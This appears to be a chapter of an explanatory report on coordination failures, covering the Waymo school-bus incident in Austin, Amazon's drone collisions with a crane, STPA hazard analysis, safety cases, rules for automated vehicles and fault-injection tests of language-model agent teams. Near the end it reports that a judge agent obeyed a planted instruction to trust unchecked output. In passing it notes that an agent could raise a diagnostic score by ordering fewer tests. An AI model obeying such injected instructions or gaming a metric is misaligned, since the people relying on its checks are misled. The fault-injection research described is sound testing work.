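The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, describes the events in Austin in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The bus had stopped at about 7:55 am in the right westbound lane of an undivided road. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms, the signs that swing out from its side, were extended. Texas law requires drivers approaching such a bus to stop and stay stopped.

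The empty Waymo car came from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus in the lane to the Waymo car's right. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, without a crash.

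Some news reports changed the story slightly. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) puts the Waymo car behind the bus, although it was oncoming. *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026) says the passing traffic prompted the car's question, but the NTSB gives only the order of events. If other cars' behaviour did make the Waymo car less confident in what it had detected, it was treating their drivers' mistake as evidence.

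### A different fault from the one in the recall

Waymo had recalled its software a month earlier because its cars were driving past school buses, but that fault was in the cars' own decision-making software. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car safety regulator, Waymo explains that its cars are designed not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. Some cars then stopped for a school bus but drove on to clear its path, because the software wrongly determined that they were in its way.

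Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles. The new software prioritizes staying put for a school bus with flashing lights or an extended stop arm over getting out of the way. This rule probably could not have prevented the January event, because it applies only if the car classifies the signals as active, and the assistant's "No" indicated that they were not.

It is unclear how well the update fixed even the original fault. The city's school district, Austin ISD (2025), counted 19 violations that autumn, five of them after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. Some of those five may have involved cars still running the old software, since the rollout took another 12 days. But according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), NHTSA found that most of the incidents it reviewed happened after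 the update was complete. The agency opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles in November 2026 to learn why.

A recall query is a set of questions, not a finding that the update failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA is keeping its total count of incidents confidential. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a citation requires someone to notice the violation. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety specialist Koopman points out that most reports come from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta depend on witnesses.

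The NTSB is also still investigating. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports that the agency added an incident from 25 March. Koopman expected the final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation began in January 2026. Until then there is no official probable cause, and it is not public how many of the other incidents involved a remote assistant.

### One word that released the car

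The question combined two conditions, that the vehicle was a school bus and that its signals were active. "No" is the right answer if either is false, so the car could not determine which one the assistant had rejected. If "Yes" and "No" were the only options, the assistant also could not reply that the picture was unclear.

A wrong "Yes" would only have made the car wait briefly, but the wrong "No" sent it past a bus where a child might have been crossing. The car had started from the safe default, like the car at the narrow passage that waits for an acknowledgement, but one person's mistaken answer was enough to override it.

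In a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo says it designed its cars to refuse unsafe paths suggested to them. A car can check a suggested path against the cyclists and kerbs its sensors detect. An answer about a bus's signals is harder to check, because the car may have asked because its own view was uncertain.

All seven companies that Markey's investigators questioned assured them that their cars will ignore dangerous advice. The investigators argue in their report that the Austin event casts doubt on this assurance. The event supports that doubt for factual answers, but it is weaker evidence about suggested paths, because the assistant in Michigan did not suggest one.

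### What the assistant could see

The public record does not show whether the assistant saw live video or a still picture, whether the stop arms were in view, or how long the answer took. The "No" could have been a considered judgement or a slip of the hand. The record also does not show what the car's own sensors reported about the signals, or whether the software weighed the answer against the sensor data.

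Markey's office asks whether the assistant had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection delivered outdated information. Neither seems likely to explain the wrong answer. The Waymo assistants who the office says lack American licences work abroad, and this one was in Michigan. The usual delay is a fraction of a second, which would not have made the signals look inactive, because the car had already stopped for the bus when it contacted the assistant and the arms were still out when it drove on.

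The traffic may have misled the assistant. Four cars had passed the bus by the time the answer came, and if they were visible on the screen, the assistant could have inferred that the signals were off. This would be a form of false consensus, because each driver who ignored the bus would have seemed to confirm that passing was allowed. This explanation remains speculation until the NTSB publishes what the assistant saw.

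Time pressure is another possible cause. Waymo says in its letter that it measures assistants on correctness and handling time, and that answers take seconds on average. An assistant who makes a mistake, it says, loses certification immediately and must retrain. Retraining may help that person, but the next assistant could get the same ambiguous question with the same poor view.

### Treating an answer as evidence

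A car could use an assistant's answer to update its own estimate of the danger, instead of treating it as permission to go. Suppose assistants wrongly answer "No" for 2% of buses with active signals and correctly answer "No" for 98% of buses without them. These figures are invented. If the car was 80% sure that the signals were active, the probability that they are active after a "No" is

0.8 × 0.02 / (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.98) = 7.5%.

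A car that drove on each time it received that answer would therefore pass an active bus about once in 13 times. The table shows how the remaining risk changes with the car's initial estimate and with a second answer.

| Car's estimate that the signals are active | After one "No" | After two independent "No" answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 0.04% |
| 80% | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| 95% | 28% | 0.8% |

The last row matters because Waymo's cars sometimes request more context even when they are confident enough to proceed. A car with strong evidence that the signals are active should not discard that evidence because one person disagrees.

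A second answer helps most when the two assistants make their mistakes independently. If both look at the same picture and a passing car hides the stop arm, both may answer "No". A different camera angle, or a picture taken a few seconds later, would make their answers more independent. Requiring a second answer only after a "No" would limit the extra work, though even a little more could be a problem when a blackout has already overloaded remote assistance.

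The car could also ask the assistant whether the red lights are flashing, whether a stop arm is out, and whether the assistant can see the side of the bus. It would then stay put if either signal was active or the view was blocked. This would remove the ambiguity in the original question, but an assistant could still misread the picture. Both redesigns are analysis, not NTSB recommendations.

The bus driver, a short distance from the car, certainly knew whether the signals were on. Koopman notes that Waymo could have used online bus-tracking apps to keep its cars away from school buses, or stopped operating during school bus hours. Either measure would have reduced the need for anyone to answer questions about the buses. The district had asked Waymo to pause operations around schools at drop-off and pick-up times, and Waymo refused.

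### Two drones, nine minutes apart

On 1 October 2025, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones hit the raised boom of a mobile crane about 1.25 miles (2 kilometres) from their base in Tolleson. The times below come from the NTSB's two preliminary reports, reproduced in Adam Report's *Amazon MK30, N791PA, and Amazon MK30, N579PA, accident* (2025).

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:30 am | The crane arrives at the work site. |
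| about 6:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area for obstructions and finds none that would affect flights. |
| 7:30 to 8:00 | Workers raise the crane. |
| 9:47:24 | The first drone leaves the delivery centre. |
| 9:49:03 | Its data recording stops about 150 feet west of the crane. |
| 9:56:25 | The second drone leaves. |
| 9:58:04 | The second drone starts to drop steeply. |
| 9:58:08 | Contact with it ends about 160 feet east of the crane. |

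The crane operator felt the first impact, stopped work and was assessing what had happened when the second drone struck. The drones were about nine minutes apart, although a police officer quoted in The Washington Times (2025) described them as flying "back to back". Each flew for 99 seconds before it ran into trouble, so the second drone was still at the delivery centre for most of that interval.

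The second drone lost 145 feet of height in four seconds. It was flying east and ended up east of the crane, so it was probably already falling after the impact. The strike therefore most likely happened at or just before 9:58:04.

The planned route was about 200 feet (61 metres) above the ground, and the crane operator estimated the top of the crane at 197.3 feet. Even if both figures were exact, a drone would have cleared the crane by less than three feet. The operator estimated that the drones hit the crane lower, at 150 to 165 feet, but the first drone's data showed it at about 200 feet just before the recording stopped. The preliminary reports do not resolve this difference. A slightly higher route would not always have cleared a crane of this model, which can reach 300.6 feet.

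### How the drones were supposed to avoid the crane

Under Amazon's normal procedure, ground crews scanned the surroundings from rooftops twice a day, in the morning and around midday. The morning scan took place at least half an hour before workers started to raise the crane, according to Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane*. The crane had stood there for nearly two hours when the first drone hit it, about two hours before the next scan was due.

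But the crane had been at the site since 5:30, so a sign of the hazard was already there during the scan. The crane was still folded on its truck. A crew looking only for tall obstacles could easily dismiss it, but one also looking for equipment likely to be raised could have called the site to ask. It is not publicly known whether this crew saw the folded crane.

The drones also carry sensors. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* describes an onboard perception system that an MK30 uses to look for a clear landing spot after a failure. The preliminary reports do not establish whether the system also detects obstacles in forward flight, or whether it detected the crane. The first drone kept its heading until the recording stopped, and the reports describe no evasive action by either drone.

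### Could a warning have stopped the second drone?

There was time for a warning, because the second drone departed seven minutes and 22 seconds after the first drone's recording ended. Until then, Amazon only had to keep the second drone on the ground, not get a warning to an aircraft in flight.

The crane operator and Amazon each had part of the information needed to prevent the second collision. The operator knew that a drone had hit the boom but apparently could not have known that another was coming. Amazon knew about the next flight but had not found the crane in its morning scan. If the first drone was also sending data to its base, Amazon's staff or software could have noticed within seconds that something was wrong. The preliminary reports mention no alert and do not establish when Amazon learned of the first strike or whether the crane operator tried to call.

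Amazon could have held the second drone without knowing about the crane. A lost signal can mean a collision, a flat battery or a harmless radio fault, but in all three cases an operator could suspend flights on that route until someone finds out what happened. If software had raised an alarm after 30 seconds of silence and a person had taken three minutes to decide, the suspension would have started at about 9:52:33, almost four minutes before the second drone left. Amazon could also have sent a message to turn the drone back during the 99 seconds after it left.

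How much such a rule would disrupt flights depends on how often drones lose contact for no serious reason. If a base makes 40 flights a day and this happens on one flight in 500, a 15-minute suspension each time would interrupt one route about every 12 or 13 days. That would be a small disruption, though these figures are also invented. The rule would be more disruptive if a network failure cut contact with every drone at once.

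### Amazon's response

Amazon paused deliveries at Tolleson and planned to resume them on 3 October, two days after the collisions, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Resume Drone Deliveries Near Phoenix After Crashes* (2025). In Gizmodo's *Amazon delivery drones crash into a crane in Arizona*, Amazon spokesperson Terrence Clark says an internal review found no issue with the drones or their supporting technology. Amazon still added what he called "enhanced visual landscape inspections" to look for moving obstructions such as cranes.

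Every drone and program may have worked as Amazon designed it. The drones may have correctly followed their assigned route using outdated information about what was on it. If so, the design allowed a second drone to take the same route after the first had crashed there, so the fleet failed even if no component malfunctioned. The diagnostic chain built from the best models had a similar weakness.

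More frequent inspections address the outdated information. Hourly scans starting at 6:58 would have found the raised crane by 8:58 at the latest, 50 minutes before the first collision. But obstacles can still appear between scans, and the first drone to meet one may crash. A warning shared within the fleet would protect the drones that follow. In its statement, Amazon offered more inspections but did not mention such a warning.

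The NTSB's preliminary reports establish facts but not probable cause, so they neither confirm nor refute Amazon's claim that its technology was sound. Obstacles near delivery routes remain a concern. Betz (2026), in *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable*, reports that an Amazon drone hit power lines and a garage in suburban Detroit in November 2026, a crash that federal agencies are also investigating.

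### A false message and a missing one

The Austin car would have stayed stopped if it had received no answer, so it needed stronger evidence before a message could release it. The second drone in Tolleson took off because it received no message to wait, and it needed a faster way to get one.

Requiring two people to confirm every message might have kept the car in Austin stopped, but it would have delayed a warning in Tolleson from reaching the delivery centre. An operator could instead decide how much confirmation a message needs by what it would make a vehicle do. One unconfirmed report of a collision would be enough to keep a drone on the ground, while a car stopped for a school bus would need a "No" from more than one person before moving.

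This rule works only where waiting is safe, and waiting is not safe for a drone in flight or a car blocking an ambulance. Faster messages would not help either if nobody had the relevant fact. Shared flight plans can warn drones about one another, but they don't include cranes, so someone has to observe a crane and report it before drones can be warned.

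## Hazard analysis and safety cases for systems that must coordinate

The two drones in Tolleson may have hit the same crane without any part failing. Hazard analysis is a systematic search, before or during use, for ways a system could cause harm. Older methods look mainly for parts that break. An engineer could check both drones part by part, asking what happens when a rotor stops or a battery runs flat, and still not foresee the second collision.

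Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) as products became more complex and dependent on software. She and John Thomas set out the method in the *STPA Handbook* (2018). STPA treats safety as a control problem. Analysts start from the harm and work back to the decisions, or missing decisions, that could lead to it.

### From a loss back to a decision

Suppose a robotaxi comes to roadworks where both directions of traffic share one lane. A worker holds a sign with STOP on one side and SLOW on the other. The car cannot read the sign with confidence, so it sends a picture to a remote assistant and asks whether it may go.

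Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) gives injury, property damage and pollution as examples. The analysts then list the hazards, which are system states that could lead to those losses. At the roadworks, one hazard is that the car is in the shared lane when oncoming traffic has priority, and the other is that it stands where it blocks other vehicles. If the analysts listed only the first hazard, a car that waited forever would count as safe.

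In the second step they draw the control structure, a diagram of who can change whose behaviour and what information comes back. Thomas (2024) draws one for an aircraft such as the X-47B, a drone that can land on an aircraft carrier. A remote operator is at the top, an automated controller in the middle and the aircraft at the bottom. Commands go down and feedback comes up. The operator and the automated controller are both controllers, and each has a process model, its current picture of whatever it controls. At the roadworks, the assistant's process model comes from a photograph that is already some seconds old.

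In the third step, the analysts take each command and look for situations in which it would be unsafe. *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) lists the four ways this can happen, which apply to the assistant's "go" as follows:

- The assistant never sends it, and the car blocks the road.
- The assistant sends it while the sign shows STOP.
- It arrives too late, after the worker has turned the sign.
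- It stays valid too long. The car sets off, stops for a digger, and then drives on under the old permission when the lane belongs to oncoming traffic.

The fourth step is to identify the causal scenarios, which are the ways each unsafe command could come about. A careful assistant might send a wrong "go" because the picture shows a second worker with another sign. *Cascaded Safety Analysis and Test Scenario Generation Techniques for Autonomous Driving*, a case study of the WATonoBus, examines what failed and why for each unsafe command. It also treats loss of control as possible when no component has failed and no person has made an error.

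### What the coordination extensions add

The basic method is clearest when one controller directs another, and helps less when several controllers share a task or exchange roles. Kip Johnson's MIT thesis, *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination* (2017), added steps for this situation. Analysts using his version, STPA-Coordination, examine four cases of flawed coordination and nine elements that coordination depends on, including authority, communication, predictability and common understanding. Pennington, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating STPA-Coordination Into SysML Using RAAML*, stress that coordination is not the same as communication. The HiddenBench agents, for example, received every message but still failed to combine their facts.

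Johnson applied the extension to the integration of drones into military and civil flight operations and identified dangerous scenarios and recommendations that were missing from the official hazard analysis. He also adapted a related method for investigating accidents and applied it to a 2003 friendly-fire incident involving a Patriot missile system in the Iraq war. Again, he found influences and recommendations that were not in the government's reports. These comparisons show that the extension can reveal more, but Johnson did both analyses himself, so another analyst might not find the same things.

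*Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) describes nine patterns of interaction in teams that a hazard analysis should cover. For example, controllers may share authority over a task, hand it over, change who commands whom, or join and leave the team. In 101 interactions taken from the aerospace literature, systems not yet in service had more of these patterns than systems already flying. Kopeikin and his co-authors caution that the sample does not represent all systems.

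They also look for unsafe combinations of commands. At the roadworks, the car and the assistant can each check the sign and check whether the lane is empty, which gives 2⁴, or 16, combinations of checks made and omitted. Either can safely leave the lane to the other as long as the other looks. Harm can follow if each leaves it to the other, as with the two agents who each expected the other to halve the dose. An analyst who examined the car and the assistant separately could easily judge each omission acceptable.

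The timing of two commands can also be unsafe. If two controllers give one command each, there are eight ways for the start or end of one command to come before the start or end of the other. The number of combinations grows quickly with team size. Three controllers with four possible actions each give 4,096. Kopeikin's *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (2024) therefore uses an algorithm that groups the combinations and automates part of the search. His method looks for gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority. He tried it on crewed aircraft working with uncrewed ones and found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed.

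The closest example to remote assistance is in *Hazard Analysis for Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, by Elias Johnson, Kopeikin and colleagues, which examines one operator supervising several drones. The operator must approve each plan that a fleet controller proposes, and the approval can come too late for the plan to serve the mission. According to the paper, one possible cause is that the fleet controller updates its plan so often that the operator is always reviewing a new one. The designer has to limit how often the plan changes, because telling the operator to hurry would not solve this.

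In *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026) applied Johnson's extension to a five-day Norwegian military course for people who control up to three drones. Trainees took turns directing the mission and operating the drones. Around these role changes, they sometimes could not tell an order from a colleague's suggestion, which delayed tasks. Alerts such as "new detection" were sometimes so frequent that trainees missed other cues. The drones' fallback routines worked reliably when the radio link failed, but trainees were unsure which sensors the drones would favour and whether they would continue their tasks. Observers had noticed coordination problems before the analysis began, so the study is stronger evidence that the method can organize known problems and turn them into design changes than that it can discover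 new ones.

### Four bad answers and a requirement for each

A hazard analysis is useful to testers once it yields requirements that a system can fail. "The car shall handle lost communication safely" is too vague to test. The table gives a testable requirement for each way the assistant's answer at the roadworks can go wrong. The time limits are invented.

| The answer is | Possible cause | Requirement | Test |
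|---|---|---|---|
| missing | The link fails, or no assistant is free. | After 20 seconds without an answer, the car leaves the traffic lane if it has a clear path. If not, it reports that it is blocking the road. | Cut the link at random moments. |
| late | The question waited in a queue. | The car ignores an answer that arrives more than 20 seconds after the question. | Delay answers by 19, 21 and 60 seconds. |
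| wrong | The assistant misreads the picture. | A "go" never overrides a vehicle that the car detects in the shared lane. | Send "go" with a vehicle approaching. |
| meant for an earlier scene | The worker turned the sign after the car took the picture. | Each answer carries the number of its picture. The car discards the answer if the sign has moved since. | Turn the sign before the answer arrives. |

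Even a quick answer can be out of date if the scene changes before it arrives. If the worker turns the sign every two minutes and an answer takes ten seconds, the sign turns during one exchange in 12. A 20-second limit would not reject any of these outdated answers. The car could not read the sign, but it may still be able to detect that the sign has moved, which is an easier task.

The requirement about wrong answers covers only mistakes that the car's own sensors can expose. If the lane is empty but the sign shows STOP, a wrong "go" still sends the car into a lane that someone else is about to enter. The operator must therefore also limit how often assistants make mistakes. If they misread 1% of such pictures, the chance of 300 correct answers in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A run of 300 staged questions without a mistake is fairly good evidence that the rate is below 1%, provided the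 pictures are as difficult as real ones and the assistants don't know which questions are staged.

Requirements can also conflict. At a busy site the scene may change every few seconds, and a car that discards each outdated answer and asks again could wait forever. Its repeated questions would also lengthen the queue for other cars. The designer could require the car to treat a second discarded answer as a missing one and leave the lane. Reading the table row by row does not reveal this problem, so testers need trials in which two things go wrong together.

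### From requirements to a safety case

A safety case connects these tests to a conclusion about safety. It has three parts: a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim. One branch for the roadworks might look like this:

- **Claim:** The car does not enter the shared lane on an outdated answer.
- **Argument:** The car ties each answer to a picture and discards it if the sign has moved, so an outdated answer can cause harm only if the car misses the movement.
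- **Evidence:** In 1,000 staged trials by day, at night and in rain, the car noticed every movement.

*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) defines a defeater as anything that weakens or invalidates a safety claim, and phrases defeaters as exceptions. One of its safety cases requires a small drone's battery to hold enough charge for the flight, and the defeater is "Unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated." For the roadworks, a defeater would be "Unless a truck hides the sign while the worker turns it." The company could respond by running trials that include trucks, requiring the car to ask again whenever it loses sight of the sign, or narrowing the claim.

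An operator might also claim that it has enough remote staff, arguing that cars get into trouble independently. The defeater is that one event can stop many cars at once, as the San Francisco blackout did. Such events are easy to miss in ordinary records. Suppose each of 100 cars has a one in 1,000 chance per day of getting stuck. If the cars get stuck independently, the chance that ten or more do so on the same day is less than one in a million billion. Now suppose all the cars also depend on one server, which fails on average once in ten years and strands every car. The average rate per car rises only from 1 to about 1.27 in 1,000 days, but the chance of a mass stoppage on any day is now one in 3,650. A company with a year of records would have about a 90% chance of having seen none.

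More driving of the same kind would answer this defeater slowly. The operator would learn more by listing what its cars share, such as power supply, mobile network, maps and software releases, and testing the loss of each across many cars at once. It could also give the cars a fallback that works without staff.

Gohar and colleagues sorted published defeaters into seven categories. The errors of reasoning include the fallacy of composition, which is inferring that a whole is safe because its parts are, and arguing from ignorance, such as concluding that a battery is healthy because no fault has appeared yet. An operator who infers independence from one year without incidents is also arguing from ignorance. Because companies publish few safety cases, the categories are based on six safety arguments from ten papers and may omit kinds of defeater that are common in practice.

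### How well the methods find real problems

Leveson and Thomas claim in their *STPA Handbook* that, in every evaluation they know of, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, often involving software or no failure at all. In some of these evaluations, the system had already had an accident and only STPA found the cause. The analysts did not know about the accident, so they could not work backwards from it. But Leveson invented the method, and other comparisons are less one-sided. *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security* cites two studies of autonomous ships that favour STPA, several that recommend combining it with another method, and one of automatic braking in which all four methods had advantages and disadvantages.

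*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA with two older methods. Fault tree analysis starts from a known hazard and works down to the combinations of events that could cause it. Failure modes and effects analysis starts from each component and works up. Three groups of seven students used each method once, on a train door controller, anti-lock brakes or an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

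| Method | Share of safety requirements | Types of requirement covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| Failure modes and effects analysis | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

The first column adds up to 100% because it shows how the students' requirements were distributed among the methods, not what share of the real hazards each method found. A long list could include duplicates and unimportant entries. STPA also took the longest, and its lead over failure modes and effects analysis shrinks to about 10% per minute of work. The wider range of types is better evidence for STPA, though the participants were students with two hours of training in each method.

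A stricter test compares an analyst's list of risks with a benchmark and counts false alarms as well as hits. *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* (McCormack, Read and colleagues, 2023) compared four methods this way, and STPA had the highest hit rate and the second-lowest rate of false alarms. But only one analyst used each method, so the result could reflect the analyst's skill rather than the method. *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2022) also checked whether analysts reach the same results when they repeat the work. STPA identified the most risks of the three methods, but its reliability and accuracy were only weak to moderate, and the differences between the methods were not statistically significant.

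Analysts must also use their judgement to decide which scenarios to deal with first, because STPA produces no probabilities. *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, a study of a radiotherapy system, prioritised the scenarios that interested the local department, often because of a recent event there. The study describes this ranking as subjective and unsuitable for other departments. The analysis also left out the wider hospital, the vendors and the regulators.

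The same choice of boundary could hide a fleet's worst problem. Analysts who draw one car and one assistant will find slow answers but may never ask how many other cars are waiting for that assistant. A larger diagram takes more time, and a common complaint is that these analyses already take too long. Pennington and colleagues spent 54 hours on the modelling for one analysis of a drone that accompanies a crewed aircraft.

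A safety case also depends on who writes it. People who have to show that a product is safe tend to look for support and overlook objections. Gohar and colleagues warn that the search for defeaters can become superficial without a systematic procedure, and note that some organizations do it only once. An outsider can get some idea of whether a safety case is more than paperwork by checking whether it changes after an incident. Any robotaxi company whose argument assumed that requests for help would be independent had good reason to revise it after December 2025.

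### Risk analysis for teams of language models

None of these comparisons involved language models, whose behaviour is harder to predict than a door controller's. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, address them in a study by Australia's Gradient Institute, a research organization, with government support. They name six ways in which a team can fail even when one organization controls all its agents:

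- One agent's errors spread to others and grow.
- Agents misread messages, lose information or get stuck in conversational loops.
- Agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs.
- Agents reinforce one another's mistakes, which produces false consensus.
- An agent makes wrong assumptions about what other agents know or want.
- Agents pursue separate targets, and the overall result suffers.

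HiddenBench measures the fifth failure, and its results often show the fourth. The third is a defeater for any safety case that counts several agents as independent checks. Suppose three diagnostic agents vote and each is wrong in 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in 2.8% of cases. If the agents run on the same model and always make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong in 10% of cases, and the unanimous votes make those wrong answers look more reliable.

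Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages, from simulation to gradually increasing exposure to real consequences. Testers should compare the results with suitable baselines, study data from operation and deliberately search for weaknesses. Above all, they should check whether a test measures what it is supposed to. The gathering score in Bedi and colleagues' diagnostic chain failed this check, since an agent could improve it by ordering fewer medical tests.

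The study covers how failures arise and how likely they are, but leaves their severity and treatment to each organization. It also focuses on exchanges between programs, so the physician or remote assistant who answers a question is mostly outside its scope. STPA can fill some of these gaps because it starts from losses and includes people as controllers. Analysts can then use the six failures as a list of causes to consider in STPA's fourth step. Combining the two is a reasonable proposal, but neither the Gradient Institute study nor the experiments on STPA have tested it.

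The follow-up study, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, extends the analysis to agents that belong to different organizations. A hospital that runs its whole diagnostic chain can change any agent in it. When cars from different makers negotiate by V2X, they can at best share an agreed set of rules, and no single maker can fix every fault in how they interact. On the open internet there may be no common authority at all. As central control weakens, more of the remedies depend on shared standards, public infrastructure and governments.

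### What the rules for automated vehicles required by December 2026

Such rules can apply to a vehicle design, to each car on the road or to the company that runs the fleet.

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, is built around the safety case. It requires claims, argument, evidence and an independent assessment, but sets no maximum crash rate. The argument must cover the support a vehicle relies on, including communication links and remote staff. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding.

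The United Nations regulation on automated driving takes a similar approach through vehicle approval. A UN working group endorsed a draft in January 2026 and sent it to a vote in June. Under the draft, a manufacturer needs an audited safety management system, a safety case, and a way to monitor its vehicles in service. UN vehicle regulations take effect about six months or more after adoption, so manufacturers did not yet have to comply in December 2026. An approval covers a type of vehicle and does not determine how many people a robotaxi company must have on duty in a particular city.

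California had the most concrete rules on communication. Its permit rules for testing driverless cars require a link between the car and a remote operator, and training for those operators. The state law behind the 30-second limit for reaching a person took effect in July 2026. It also gives a company two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid an area after emergency officials send a message marking it. In 2025, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles also proposed requiring companies to submit a safety case for a permit.

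Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 separates responsibility for the vehicle from responsibility for its operation. One company is responsible for how an authorized vehicle drives. For journeys without a responsible person on board, a licensed operator must detect and respond to problems, so the licence also covers remote staff. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. Before then, in its code of practice for trials, it advises companies to prepare a safety case and publish a shortened version.

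| Rule | Binding in December 2026 | What it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | No, voluntary | A vehicle design and its support |
| UN regulation | Not yet | A type of vehicle |
| California's rules | Yes | Each car, and the whole fleet in an emergency |
| Britain's 2024 Act | Mostly not yet | A vehicle through authorization, a fleet through the operator's licence |

California's two-minute rule would have applied to the messages San Francisco sent during the blackout. But the two minutes start only when officials send a message, and a car waiting at a junction for an answer may be unable to leave. The joint exercises SFMTA requested could test that situation before a real emergency.

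## Testing agent teams with deliberate faults and tracing who caused a failure

In fault injection, engineers deliberately make messages, sensors or agents fail, for example by cutting the link to the car at the roadworks or delaying the assistant's answer. They have long tested hardware and computer networks this way because many faults are too rare to wait for and too dangerous to encounter for the first time in real use.

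Suppose a hospital wants to test a team of agents that recommends drug doses. The tester first runs a case normally and confirms that the dose is right. The tester then repeats the case with one fault, such as dropping the message with the kidney result, delivering it after the prescription, replacing it with last year's result, or switching off the agent that reads laboratory values. The tester records whether any agent notices the fault, whether the team gets the right value some other way, and how wrong the final dose is. Without the normal run, the tester could not tell whether the fault caused the error.

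### Damaged messages and second routes

In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested language-model teams on 100 tasks, including online shopping, website administration and software repair. They injected 15,882 faults by dropping messages, delaying them past a deadline, removing part of their content, altering them or replacing them with old ones.

The experiment compared three arrangements. In the first, a chain, a planner instructs a worker, whose evidence goes to a verifier and then to an agent that makes the decision. In the second, a supervisor both gives the worker the task and judges the evidence. The third is the chain with an extra route that sends the worker's evidence directly to the deciding agent.

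With faults, the chain completed 3.3% of its tasks and the supervised team 3.2%, compared with 53.0% for the chain with the extra route. Nearly all of this advantage came from tasks where the fault affected the worker's final evidence. When that message disappeared, the extra route raised success by about 66 percentage points. When the fault hit an earlier message, the extra route changed success by less than one point, because the worker never received the information that both routes needed.

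In the main experiment, the faults never affected the extra route, so its advantage there is partly due to the experiment's design. A follow-up experiment exposed the route to faults in stages. It also added a safeguard that resends lost messages, discards duplicates, and refetches evidence that fails a check. The table shows how many of 18 runs succeeded when a fault altered the evidence.

| Messages with the fault | Chain | Chain with safeguard | Extra route | Extra route with safeguard |
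|---|---|---|---|---|
| First delivery of the evidence | 0 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| First delivery and repeat deliveries | 0 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Every route | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A backup therefore helps only if the same fault doesn't affect it. For example, two copies of a scan report offer no protection if the same faulty program produced both.

A team can also recover by looking up the lost information again. In the website administration tasks, the worker consulted pages repeatedly, so it could often succeed despite losing one result. Of the 110 such runs without the extra route, 82 later received another table, and 74 of those succeeded. All 28 runs that received no later table failed. When the fault instead removed the worker's finished evidence, no agent went back to the website, and all 110 runs failed. Similarly, a hospital team can replace a lost blood result more easily while an agent is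 still ordering tests than after the team has moved on to the diagnosis.

About a fifth of the failures gave no immediate sign. This share was zero when the worker's evidence was missing or late, but 76.2% when the evidence arrived incomplete. In one run, the verifier accepted a message that looked normal even though three required pieces of evidence had been cut from it. The extra route barely reduced these silent failures, from 17.6% of runs to 16.6%.

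The answer in that run was correct but counted as a failure because the required evidence was missing. The failure rates in this experiment therefore include unsupported answers as well as wrong ones. A hospital would still worry about an unsupported diagnosis, though a wrong one would do more harm.

### Faults inside the agents

In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) injected 15 kinds of fault into three existing systems, including errors in the agents' plans, facts and instructions. They took the tasks each system completed without faults and measured what share it still completed with a fault. When plans contained impossible steps, MetaGPT, a chain of agents that writes software, still completed as few as 43.8% of these tasks. Table-Critic, which answers questions about tables and has a judge that sends faulty answers back, still completed more than 89%. The feedback loop probably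 helped, but the systems worked on different tasks, so the comparison does not isolate the loop's effect.

The loop protected the team only while the judge checked the other agents' work. Jia and colleagues told the judge to trust another agent's output without checking it, then planted errors in that output. Table-Critic still solved 70.6% of its tasks with DeepSeek-V3 but only 6.3% with GPT-5, the stronger model, because GPT-5 obeyed the bad instruction and DeepSeek-V3 often ignored it. Operators should therefore repeat the fault tests when they upgrade a model, even if the new model scores better on ordinary tasks.

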